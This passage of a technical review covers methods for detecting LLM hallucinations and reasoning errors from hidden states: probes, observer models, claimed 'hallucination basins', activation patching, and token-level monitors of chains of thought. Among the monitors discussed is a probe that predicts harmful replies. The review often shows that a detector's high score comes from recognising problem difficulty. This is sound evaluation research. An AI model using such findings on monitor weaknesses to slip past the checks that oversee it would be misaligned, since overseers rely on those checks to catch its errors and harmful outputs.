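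The most likely cause is too little training data. DRIFT had more than 100 numbers for every training answer, which makes memorising easy. In RAGTruth, a single unsupported detail can make a long and otherwise accurate summary count as a hallucination, so the signal is fainter than in HaluBench and takes more examples to learn. SAPLMA also reads only the last token, and Rathmayr and colleagues found that reading a single token lowered scores by at least 0.07 compared with averaging. Reduced precision may have contributed. Rathmayr and colleagues saw drops of 0.02 to 0.16 when a probe trained at one precision ran at another, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 4-bit weights throughout. With only about 31 hallucinated answers in the test set, random variation could shift a score by 0.12 either way, which is enough to hide a weak signal but not one strong enough to score 0.88.

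Earlier results also support the higher figures. Rathmayr and colleagues list published AUROCs on Llama outputs from RAGTruth of 0.80 for SAPLMA and 0.81 for semantic entropy probes. These two methods scored 0.46 and 0.49 in the comparison of 22, but the published results suggest that probes can work on RAGTruth. A shared procedure for generating, labelling and scoring answers would prevent such conflicts, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) provides one for detectors based on repeated answers, output probabilities or internal states.

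The 0.89 is somewhat inflated, but most of the signal remains after controlling for model and answer length. The score pools answers from six models that hallucinate at very different rates, from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, so a probe could beat chance just by recognising Mistral's style. When each model's answers are scored separately, the average falls to 0.857, with 0.811 for GPT-4. Longer answers also contain more errors, and length alone scores 0.664, but comparing answers of similar length lowers the best probe's score only from 0.894 to 0.881.

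### Detection by a model that did not write the answer

Rathmayr and colleagues call the second model an *observer*. It reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer as plain text in one pass, without generating anything. They knew of no earlier probe of this kind, but *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had introduced one over a year earlier. Its linear probe used an observer's hidden state at the final full stop to decide whether a sentence agreed with the preceding text. On news summaries and a new set of contradictory stories, the probe reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect.

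An observer has no access to the computation that produced the answer, so it can only use the text and its own knowledge. It is unsurprising that an observer can detect unsupported statements this way, since it reads both the source and the answer. LettuceDetect, a much smaller classifier trained to mark unsupported passages, scored 0.864 on the same RAGTruth answers, only 0.03 below the best observer probe. Averaging the two scores gave 0.924, so they make partly different mistakes.

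Asking the observer models directly worked much less well than probing their hidden states. When Rathmayr and colleagues prompted the same four models to say whether any part of the answer lacked support, the AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. The hidden states evidently contain information that the models' stated verdicts do not reflect. But part of the gap reflects training, because the probe had learned from 15,090 labelled answers, while the models received a single untuned prompt.

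The probe also depends little on which model wrote the answer. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data changed its score by no more than about 0.02. The RAGTruth probes, applied to HaluEval without further training, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. These probes could not have learned features specific to HaluEval, so its question-answering part must contain some real sign of unsupported answers, unless the probes used something both datasets share, such as answer length.

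To detect factual errors, an observer has to know the subject. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on each of several models' own trivia answers, then tested it on the other models' answers. Qwen3-32B usually made the best detector whichever model had written the answer, so a detector's size mattered more than whether it had written the answer itself. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but it had been trained on answers from that model, so familiarity with their style could explain the difference.

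The same pattern appears for locating errors within an answer. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucinated passage in text by SmolLM2-1.7B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Mistral-7B. Classifiers using the hidden states of another model reading the text could match or beat those using the writer's own, even when the reading model was smaller. With the writers' own states, the best F1 for the first token was only 0.35, partly because such tokens make up about 2% of the text or less.

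An operator can check a closed model's output without white-box access to that model by running an open model beside it as an observer. This requires an extra pass, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds on one A100 graphics processor, whereas a probe on the generating model uses hidden states that already exist.

These results also weaken the idea that a hidden-state detector detects fabrication as it happens. A probe on the model that generated an answer may work largely because that model, like any other, also processes the text it has produced. Measuring what the generating model's own state adds would require applying the same method to it and to an equally capable model that only reads the same answers. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run that comparison, and could not have run it for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, whose hidden states are not public.

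## Whether the trajectory causes a hallucination or only accompanies it

A probe can predict an error from hidden states that do not contribute to it. Two papers from April 2026 make the stronger claim that when a model hallucinates, its hidden-state trajectory has entered a region that is hard to leave. If so, the shape of the trajectory would explain the error, and pushing the trajectory out of the region should correct it.

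### Attractors and basins

The claim borrows two terms from the theory of dynamical systems, which studies rules applied repeatedly. An *attractor* is a state or set of states to which nearby paths return. Its *basin* is the set of starting points from which paths lead to it. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares the basin to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows to the lowest point.

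Repeatedly squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and so on towards 0, while repeatedly squaring 1.1 gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and so on without limit. The attractor is 0, and its basin is every number between −1 and 1. If a disturbance moves the first sequence from 0.43 to 0.6, the sequence still approaches 0.

Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, noted that mathematicians had not agreed on the most useful definition of an attractor, and proposed one based on where paths probably end up in the long run. A layer trajectory has no long run because the model applies each layer only once, and layer 21 may change a state that layer 20 would leave unchanged. The token trajectory comes closer to fitting this definition, but each new token also lengthens the text the model is processing.

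Some systems meet the textbook conditions. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that search for a fixed point of one repeated block. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies a model that refines a text in repeated passes. Applying a frozen, simplified version of the feedback between passes 200 times reduced the relative change per pass from 0.116 to about 0.00009, so the path had reached a fixed point. This fixed point was linked to repetitive text, not to false statements.

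In an ordinary model, a researcher can run a weaker test by disturbing a hidden state and checking whether later layers bring it back. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates the state at layer 2 and records the smallest angle that changes the second-to-last layer by more than a set amount. A cluster of similar states proves little without such a disturbance, because it may be an artefact of sampling or of the prompt template, as *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns. Evidence for a hallucination basin would also have to show that disturbed states return to a false answer, and do so more strongly than disturbed states generally return to their original positions.

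### Hallucination Basins

Cherukuri and Varshney adapt the definition to layers with different weights by letting the centre of the basin move. Their centre at layer $\ell$, $\mu^{(\ell)}$, is the average hidden state over 1,000 uninformative inputs such as "The" or "Hello". The basin is a ball around it. Paths that enter the ball should stay in it, and states inside it should give the same output whatever the context. A layer $f_\ell$ contracts towards the centre if

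$$\lVert f_\ell(h) - \mu^{(\ell+1)} \rVert \le \alpha \, \lVert h - \mu^{(\ell)} \rVert \quad \text{with } \alpha < 1$$

If α is 0.9, ten layers shrink the distance to 35% of its original value. Trapping follows from this inequality, so the theory depends on whether real layers satisfy it.

The proof assumes that each layer brings nearby states inside the ball closer together. This holds if $\alpha = L_{\text{norm}}(1 + L_{\text{attention}} + L_{\text{feed-forward}})$ is below 1, where each $L$ limits how much that operation can stretch the difference between two states. Cherukuri and Varshney assume that $L_{\text{norm}}$ is below 1 and state that a suitable radius then brings $\alpha$ below 1. But if $L_{\text{norm}}$ is 0.9 and the other two add up to 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1.35, and shrinking the ball may not bring it below 1. The proof also assumes that the model normalises the running sum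 after every layer, which Llama and Qwen models do not do. For Llama-3.2-1B, the paper counts how often paths that enter the ball leave it again, but this does not test contraction, because a path can stay in the ball without any force pulling it back.

The theory's main prediction is that the spread of hidden states depends on the type of task. When a question has one right answer, hallucinated states should collapse towards a point while factual ones stay spread out. In open-ended tasks such as summarisation, both should spread out. Common misconceptions should form several competing basins. In small models, the measured ratio of factual to hallucinated variance fits these predictions. It was 1.8 to 10 on questions with one answer, 1.0 to 1.5 on summaries, and 1.2 to 1.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

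The theorem offered to explain this pattern states that the ratio is at least $C \log(|\mathcal{A}| + 1)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of valid answers. This bound rises with the number of answers, but the measured ratio falls. The two are compatible only if $C$ is much smaller for open-ended tasks, in which case the pattern would be explained by the difference in $C$ rather than by the number of answers.

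Cherukuri and Varshney then tested whether distance to the basin detects hallucinations:

| Model (AUROC) | MuSiQue | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.57 | – | 0.94 |
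| Mistral-7B | – | 0.70 | – | 0.94 |

The predicted order reverses in the two largest models, where misconceptions are far easier to detect than questions with one answer. The tests also use a different centre from the theory. The score compares the distances to the average factual state and the average hallucinated state, both computed from labelled examples, so it measures nearly the same thing as the mean shift. The HaluEval and MuSiQue prompts contain the answer, and the labels come with the datasets, so these tests use supplied answers. Llama-3.2-1B separated the MuSiQue answers perfectly at layer 1, which is too early for much fact-checking.

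The paper's causal test, run on five prompts, adds a vector to the model's hidden states during generation, pushing them towards the average hallucinated state. This raised the estimated probability of hallucination more than random or perpendicular vectors did. But the estimate came from a classifier trained to separate the same hallucinated and non-hallucinated states, so moving a state towards the hallucinated group raises the score almost automatically, whether or not the text becomes less true.

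### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching is a more direct causal test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with the corresponding saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, the replaced activation carried information about the landmark.

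Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, applied this to true and false answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, gave to the same prompt. The 61 prompts included plain facts, false premises ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") and invented entities such as the "Krasnov Effect". The model completed each prompt 20 times at temperature 0.7, and a program searched for strings that marked a completion as true or false.

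Twenty-seven prompts (44%) were split, meaning they had at least two true and two false completions. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", three completions were true (Naypyidaw) and 17 were false (usually Yangon, the former capital). Comparing completions of the same prompt removes differences in difficulty between prompts, which confound most of the detection results above.

The true and false runs share a prompt, so their hidden states are identical before the first token is generated. One token later, the model's predictions differed sharply between the runs for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Some difference is expected, because random sampling had picked different cities and the model was processing a different text in each run.

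Akarlar then patched the newest token's state one layer at a time, running three trials on each of eight of the split prompts. Copying a false run's state into a true run at layer 20 made the output false in 21 of 24 trials (87.5%). The reverse patch worked best at layer 24, where it made the output true in 8 of 24 trials (33.3%). Averaged over all layers, the first patch succeeded in 68.5% of trials and the reverse patch in 16%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

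### What the corruption rate shows

The controls cover only the repair direction:

| Patch into a false run | Became true | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| True state, same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| True state, different prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
| Another false state, same prompt | 12.5% | 24 |
| No patch, prompt sampled again | 10.4% | 48 |

The 33.3% rate differs from the unpatched rate with p = 0.025 and from the different-prompt control with p = 0.056. It is the best result from 28 layers, and neither p-value corrects for that selection.

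Akarlar uses the same 10.4% baseline for corruption, but that is the share of unpatched outputs that were *true*. The correct baseline is the share that were false. Across the 27 split prompts, 297 of 540 ordinary completions were false, or 55%.

Another part of the experiment nearly provides the missing control. Akarlar patched layer 20 at each of generation steps 0 to 4 and reports corruption rates of 58% to 67%. At step 0 the true and false runs have the same hidden state, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. Yet this patch appears to have "corrupted" about as many runs as the patches at later steps.

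The 87.5% rate could also be due to chance, since it was the highest of 28 results. If the true rate were 68.5% at every layer, 24-trial results would vary with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, and the highest of 28 would be about 87% on average. The observed standard deviation across layers was 9.1 points. When Akarlar patched the same layer and step again in a separate test, the rate was 58.3%.

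Patching four steps instead of one raised the number of repaired trials from 3 (12.5%) to 8 (33.3%), which Akarlar takes as a sign of a deep basin. But four patches in a row also give the model more of the true answer's content, which would help with or without a basin.

The experiment therefore shows at most that a matching true state sometimes corrects a false run in one small model. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory and calls for at least 100 trials per condition.

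A further test used the hidden state at the end of each prompt to predict how often that prompt would produce false completions. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.78 across all 61 prompts, but −0.05 among prompts about invented entities and −0.20 among prompts with false premises, so the predictions mostly reflected the type of prompt.

### Why asymmetry does not prove a basin

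Even a well-controlled asymmetry between corruption and repair could still arise without an attractor. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a circuit whose output is right only if components A and B both work. Corrupting either one breaks the output, but if both are corrupt, restoring only one does not repair it. The asymmetry reverses in a circuit where either component is enough, because restoring one then repairs the output, but corrupting only one does not break it.

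The choice of prompts can also produce an asymmetry. Of the 27 split prompts, 20 state a falsehood or ask about something that does not exist. A patch changes one hidden state but not the prompt, so the prompt still affects everything the model writes afterwards.

Repair is not always hard. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) ran a model with retrieved text that either supported or contradicted the right procedure. Copying one state from early in the supported run's answer into the contradicted run shifted probability back towards valid answers, and worked much better than patching all the states over the retrieved text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) found that small attention-only models sometimes recovered from corrupted inputs even though they had been trained only on clean ones.

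### Basins around ordinary text

The best evidence for basins concerns hidden states in general. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions within which small changes to a state barely affect the output, with boundaries that sharpen during training. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped such regions in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated a hidden state $x$ in a circle without changing its length:

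$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert \, (\hat{x} \cos\theta + u \sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1, and $u$ is a direction perpendicular to it. They passed the whole circle through several layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. Points near a natural state ended up closer together than points farther round the circle, and the stretching peaked between one natural state and another. Artificial states with similar statistics mostly shared a single basin.

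These basins can affect behaviour. Moving one token's state into a "refusal" basin made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese. On unfamiliar text, the share of Chinese next tokens was 77.9% when they aimed for the Chinese basin, compared with 74.8% when they used the best fixed push.

They took their natural states from ordinary web text, without separating true text from false. If later layers pull most states back, the failure of a repair may not be specific to hallucination. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise found that the effect of an injected vector decayed exponentially over later layers.

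### An explanation from token probabilities

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, explain some of the same errors without geometry. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the possible openings of that answer a total probability of 50%, split mainly between "Saint", "C" and "St". The wrong opening "Mos" had 31%, more than any single correct opening, so the model chose it.

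Across nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 16% to 47% of wrong short answers were cases where the model had given at least 20% probability to first tokens that could begin the right answer. In about four-fifths of those cases, the first token was compatible with the right answer and the error came later, as with "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the model knew the answer, since many names begin with "Adam". But it is evidence against the idea that the first token generally determines whether an answer is false.

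### Prediction, control and explanation

The basin papers combine three claims that need separate evidence: that a hidden state predicts an error, that changing the state changes the output, and that the geometry of the trajectory explains why the error occurs.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two together on seven GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The models generated their own answers to 500 trivia questions, and probes detected the wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73. Pushing the state along the probe's direction, at one layer and before the first token, corrected none of the wrong answers at any of six strengths. The exact zero is odd because the paper also reports it for random sampling, which should correct some wrong answers by luck. Even if the result is right, it shows only that this kind of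 push doesn't correct wrong answers.

A monitor that raises an alarm only has to predict hallucinations, so it can rely on a trajectory that accompanies them without causing them. If a system edits hidden states to prevent errors, the edits must also reduce those errors, which has to be tested by checking whether the resulting text is true. Neither system strictly needs the geometric explanation, although a correct one could help predict whether a signal will carry over to a new model or subject.

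For an alarm, it is more important to compare the probe with predictors that need less computation. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters that Roy and colleagues tested, the probability the model gave its own answer detected errors better than the probe did, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 against 0.66 to 0.73. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could give a warning before the model wrote anything, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.60 to 0.66.

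## Hidden states over the course of a reasoning chain

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, and they call one attempt at a problem a trace. The detectors described so far mostly reduce an answer to one hidden state or one layer trajectory. A trace also has a long token trajectory, and several groups have tested whether it can be used to predict a wrong answer before the model gives it. Their AUROCs reach 0.87 on mathematics. But most of these tests compare attempts at different problems, so a detector could score well just by recognising hard problems.

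### Turning a trace into a path

The most detailed path has one point per token. Researchers can measure its step lengths and angles as in Chain-of-Embedding, but between neighbouring tokens at one layer instead of between neighbouring layers. This path is jagged because neighbouring tokens can be as different as a digit and a full stop. Researchers smooth it by keeping one point per reasoning step or by summarising a sliding window of a few dozen tokens. They can also run a probe at every token and track its score, which replaces a path in thousands of dimensions with a single curve.

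A recurrence plot shows where a path returns to places it has already visited. It is a square grid with the tokens along both sides, and it marks the cell for tokens $i$ and $j$ when their hidden states are closer than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } d(h_i, h_j) < \varepsilon, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

If a model repeats a passage, the marked cells form a line parallel to the main diagonal, because each state in the second copy matches one in the first. Jaca and colleagues made these plots for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. At the first layer, the marked cells looked much like random noise. At the last layer, they formed many short diagonals, so stretches of text stayed similar for a while and then diverged. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until they dominate, produce the same pattern.

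To test this sensitivity, they added a tiny random change to the prompt's embeddings and had the model pick the most likely token at each step. In about 90% of pairs, the original and altered runs began with the same tokens, and their hidden states stayed close until one token differed, then separated abruptly. The experiment did not compare right and wrong answers, but it suggests a limit on early warnings. As in Akarlar's pairs of completions, two attempts at the same problem share their hidden states until they first differ in a token, so until then no detector can predict which of them will fail.

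### Movement across tokens and layers

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, combine movement in both directions through the grid of hidden states. If $h_t^\ell$ is the hidden state of the $t$-th generated token after layer $\ell$, the two step sizes are

$$\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,\ell} = \lVert h_t^\ell - h_{t-1}^\ell \rVert \qquad \Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,\ell} = \lVert h_t^\ell - h_t^{\ell-1} \rVert$$

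Their score, StALT (spatiotemporal amplitude of latent transition), is the average step size from token to token, with more weight on the layers that change the state most:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\,\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,\ell} \qquad w_{t,\ell} = \frac{\exp(\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,\ell}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,k}/\tau)}$$

Suppose three layers change a token's state by 5, 2 and 9, and its state at those layers is 30, 10 and 12 away from the previous token's. With $\tau = 1$, the third layer gets 98% of the weight, so the token contributes 12.3. The real weights seem just as lopsided. For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, AUROC was the same to four decimals at $\tau = 1$ and as $\tau$ approached zero, where the layer with the largest change gets all the weight.

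StALT needs no labels, and a higher value should indicate a correct answer. Furuya and Tanimura tested it on the models' own answers to school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and a broad set of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro). Each cell gives the AUROC of StALT, followed by the AUROC from treating shorter traces as more likely to be correct.

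| Questions | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM3-3B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.69 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
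| MMLU-Pro, humanities and social subjects | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.72 |

StALT matched or beat the token count in 13 of 15 cases with the Qwen3 models, but did worse in all ten cases with the other two reasoning models. The pattern first appeared in Qwen3-0.6B, so it may be partly specific to the Qwen3 family. On two models without this kind of reasoning training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, StALT scored only 0.41 to 0.59.

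Length does not explain all of the signal, since StALT still separated right from wrong answers among Qwen3-4B traces of similar length on MATH-500. Furuya and Tanimura also conclude that the signal lies mainly in how far the state moves, not in its direction, because the cosine similarity of neighbouring tokens had an AUROC of only 0.16 to 0.19 for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K. But an AUROC that far below 0.5 means that similarity separates right from wrong answers well once its sign is reversed. Similarity falls as movement increases, so dissimilarity would score 0.81 to 0.84, about the same as StALT.

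A threshold for StALT would also need to be reset whenever the task or the mode of use changed. Turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised both StALT and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, but on GPQA-Diamond it raised accuracy and lowered StALT.

### Right and wrong solutions at the last steps

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), Sun, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft kept one hidden state per reasoning step. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems in a fixed format, with a marker before each step and another before the final answer, and recorded the hidden state just before each marker. The table gives the average distance between successive hidden states at the last layer.

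| Movement | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions started out similar and diverged late. Those of incorrect solutions moved less, as in the StALT results. A logistic regression on the change from step 1 to step 2 predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.63. When the regression instead used the state before the answer marker and the change leading up to it, AUROC averaged 0.83 across layers and reached 0.87 at the best layer.

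Sun and colleagues infer that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself. The evidence for this is weak. The state before the answer marker scored 0.81 alone, and adding the movement raised the score by only 0.02, less than the variation of about 0.04 between random seeds.

Their other controls are stronger. Over three seeds, the late features averaged 0.85 at the best layer, compared with 0.65 for the number of steps and 0.77 for logit-lens measures such as entropy. Balancing the lengths of right and wrong solutions barely changed the result. But the detector did not transfer well, scoring 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU, and only 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the model could choose its own format.

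The signal also led to few corrections. When the detector predicted a wrong answer, Sun and colleagues inserted another step marker to make the model continue working. This corrected 26 wrong answers but made 14 right answers wrong, a net gain of 0.9 percentage points over the 1,319 test questions. Inserting the marker regardless of the prediction lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

### The spectrum of a sliding window

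*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a window of the last $N$ tokens by how their hidden states spread out. It joins each token's states from several layers into one vector and stacks these vectors into a matrix. The window's spectrum consists of the values $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / N$, where $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values. These values play the same role as the eigenvalues in matrix entropy.

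A window with $\lambda$ values of 8, 1 and 1 varies mostly along one direction. Its largest value is 8 times the next, and the entropy of the three values' shares of their total is 0.92 bits. For a window with values of 4, 3 and 3, the ratio is 1.3 and the entropy is 1.57 bits. EigenTrack computes 22 such statistics, including the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, the spectrum expected from pure noise. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, turns the series of statistics into a score.

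The best version of EigenTrack reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 on seven Llama, Qwen, Mistral and LLaVA models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The labels make these figures hard to interpret. Ettori and colleagues gave each model a passage with either its own question or an unrelated one, labelled the answers to unrelated questions as hallucinated, and had a larger model check them. The two groups therefore differed before the model wrote anything, so the detector may have learned to recognise questions that do not fit the passage. The answers were also at most 128 tokens long, so EigenTrack gives a way to summarise a window but no evidence about long reasoning.

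### A probe's score over time

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, ran a probe at every token of the prompt and the chain of thought. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma-4 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A probe on single tokens was too unstable to follow, as its score changed by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens. They therefore had the probe convert each hidden state to a vector $z_i$ and keep the largest value so far in each position:

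$$\bar z_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

For example, after the vectors (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1), the pooled vector is (0.5, 0.9). The score can still fall, because a large value in some positions lowers it. A second classifier uses features of the score's curve, such as its mean, its slope and how often it crosses that mean.

The main task was to predict whether the model's reply would be harmful. The pooled probe, which took the maximum over tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for single tokens. Averaging over tokens instead gave 0.913. This contradicts the abstract of an earlier version for an ICML 2026 workshop, in which Chrabąszcz and colleagues described averaging as near random.

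The shape of the curve helped most where the pooled probe failed, and only slightly where the probe already worked well. With Gemma-4-12B, on one dataset that neither the probe nor the second classifier had trained on, the probe scored 0.31 and the curve features scored 0.80.

Wrong answers in mathematics were harder to predict. The pooled probe scored 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the second classifier on six categories of MATH problems and tested it on the seventh, the curve features added 0.06 on average. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, the curve features brought no gain for the Qwen and Llama models.

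In mathematics, the classifier performed nearly at its best with only the first 5% of the chain. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost immediately. But the model has had little chance to make a mistake in the first 5%, and the classifier's features also draw on the probe's scores on the prompt. A classifier that recognised hard problems would also perform nearly at its best this early.

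### Same-problem and cross-problem pairs

AUROC compares every failed attempt with every successful one, whether the two come from the same problem or from different problems. Bulut (2026) uses this distinction in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* to separate the two possible sources of a high score.

Let $N_{\text{same}}$ and $N_{\text{cross}}$ be the numbers of pairs of each kind. Let $W_{\text{same}}$ and $W_{\text{cross}}$ be the numbers in which the failure gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Then

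$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{W_{\text{same}} + W_{\text{cross}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{cross}}}$$

If $r$ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem, this becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = r \, \frac{W_{\text{same}}}{N_{\text{same}}} + (1 - r)\, \frac{W_{\text{cross}}}{N_{\text{cross}}}$$

The first fraction is the within-task AUROC. The second is the AUROC between problems.

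Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each, failing once on the easy one and nine times on the hard one. A detector ignores the content of the attempts and scores each attempt by its problem's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9.

| Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Pairs | Higher score | Counted as wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failure | 81 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
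| Easy problem | Easy problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | Success | 0 |

Counting each tie as half, the detector ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. All 18 same-problem pairs are ties, so its within-task AUROC is 0.50. Any score that depends only on the problem has a within-task AUROC of 0.50, including the task-only predictor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested on agents.

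With only one attempt per problem, as in many benchmarks, $r$ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no same-problem comparisons at all. Adding attempts changes this less than one might expect. For $k$ attempts at each of $P$ problems with failure rates $p_i$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)}{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)\left(\sum_i (1 - p_i)\right)} \le \frac{1}{P}$$

The two sides are equal when all problems are equally hard. With 128 problems, fewer than 1% of the pairs come from the same problem, however many attempts there are. Researchers need to compute the within-task figure separately to learn whether a detector can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

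### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut first measured how well difficulty alone predicts failure, using a public set of 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 mathematics problems. The predictor scored each solution by how often the model's *other* solutions to the same problem were correct. Although 92% of the problems had just one other solution, the AUROC was 0.873 (95% interval 0.870 to 0.876). On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.917. Published probes for reasoning, including the one by Sun and colleagues, score between 0.79 and 0.95.

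This predictor is useful as a baseline but not as a practical monitor, because it needs other attempts that someone has already graded. Its high score doesn't prove that the published probes detect only difficulty.

To test this directly, Bulut rebuilt a probe like the one in Joey David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which had reached 0.84 from the first four tokens. Bulut used 256 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems, replayed the text through a 4-bit copy of the model to recover the hidden states, and trained and tested the probe on different problems. The pooled column below uses eight solutions per problem. The within-problem column uses all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect solutions.

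| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC (95% interval) | Within-problem AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919) | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| 16 | 0.586 (0.461 to 0.706) | 0.495 (0.467 to 0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 (0.422 to 0.702) | 0.525 (0.494 to 0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 (0.425 to 0.664) | 0.515 (0.491 to 0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 (0.428 to 0.656) | 0.497 (0.468 to 0.526) |

The probe reproduced the published result on a mix of different problems, but could not rank attempts at the same problem. Its score on the mixed problems also fell quickly. Bulut attributes this to information from the prompt, which is strong in the first few hidden states and fades as the model writes. Problem difficulty remained an excellent predictor on these solutions, with an AUROC of 0.981, but the probe could no longer detect it from the newest token.

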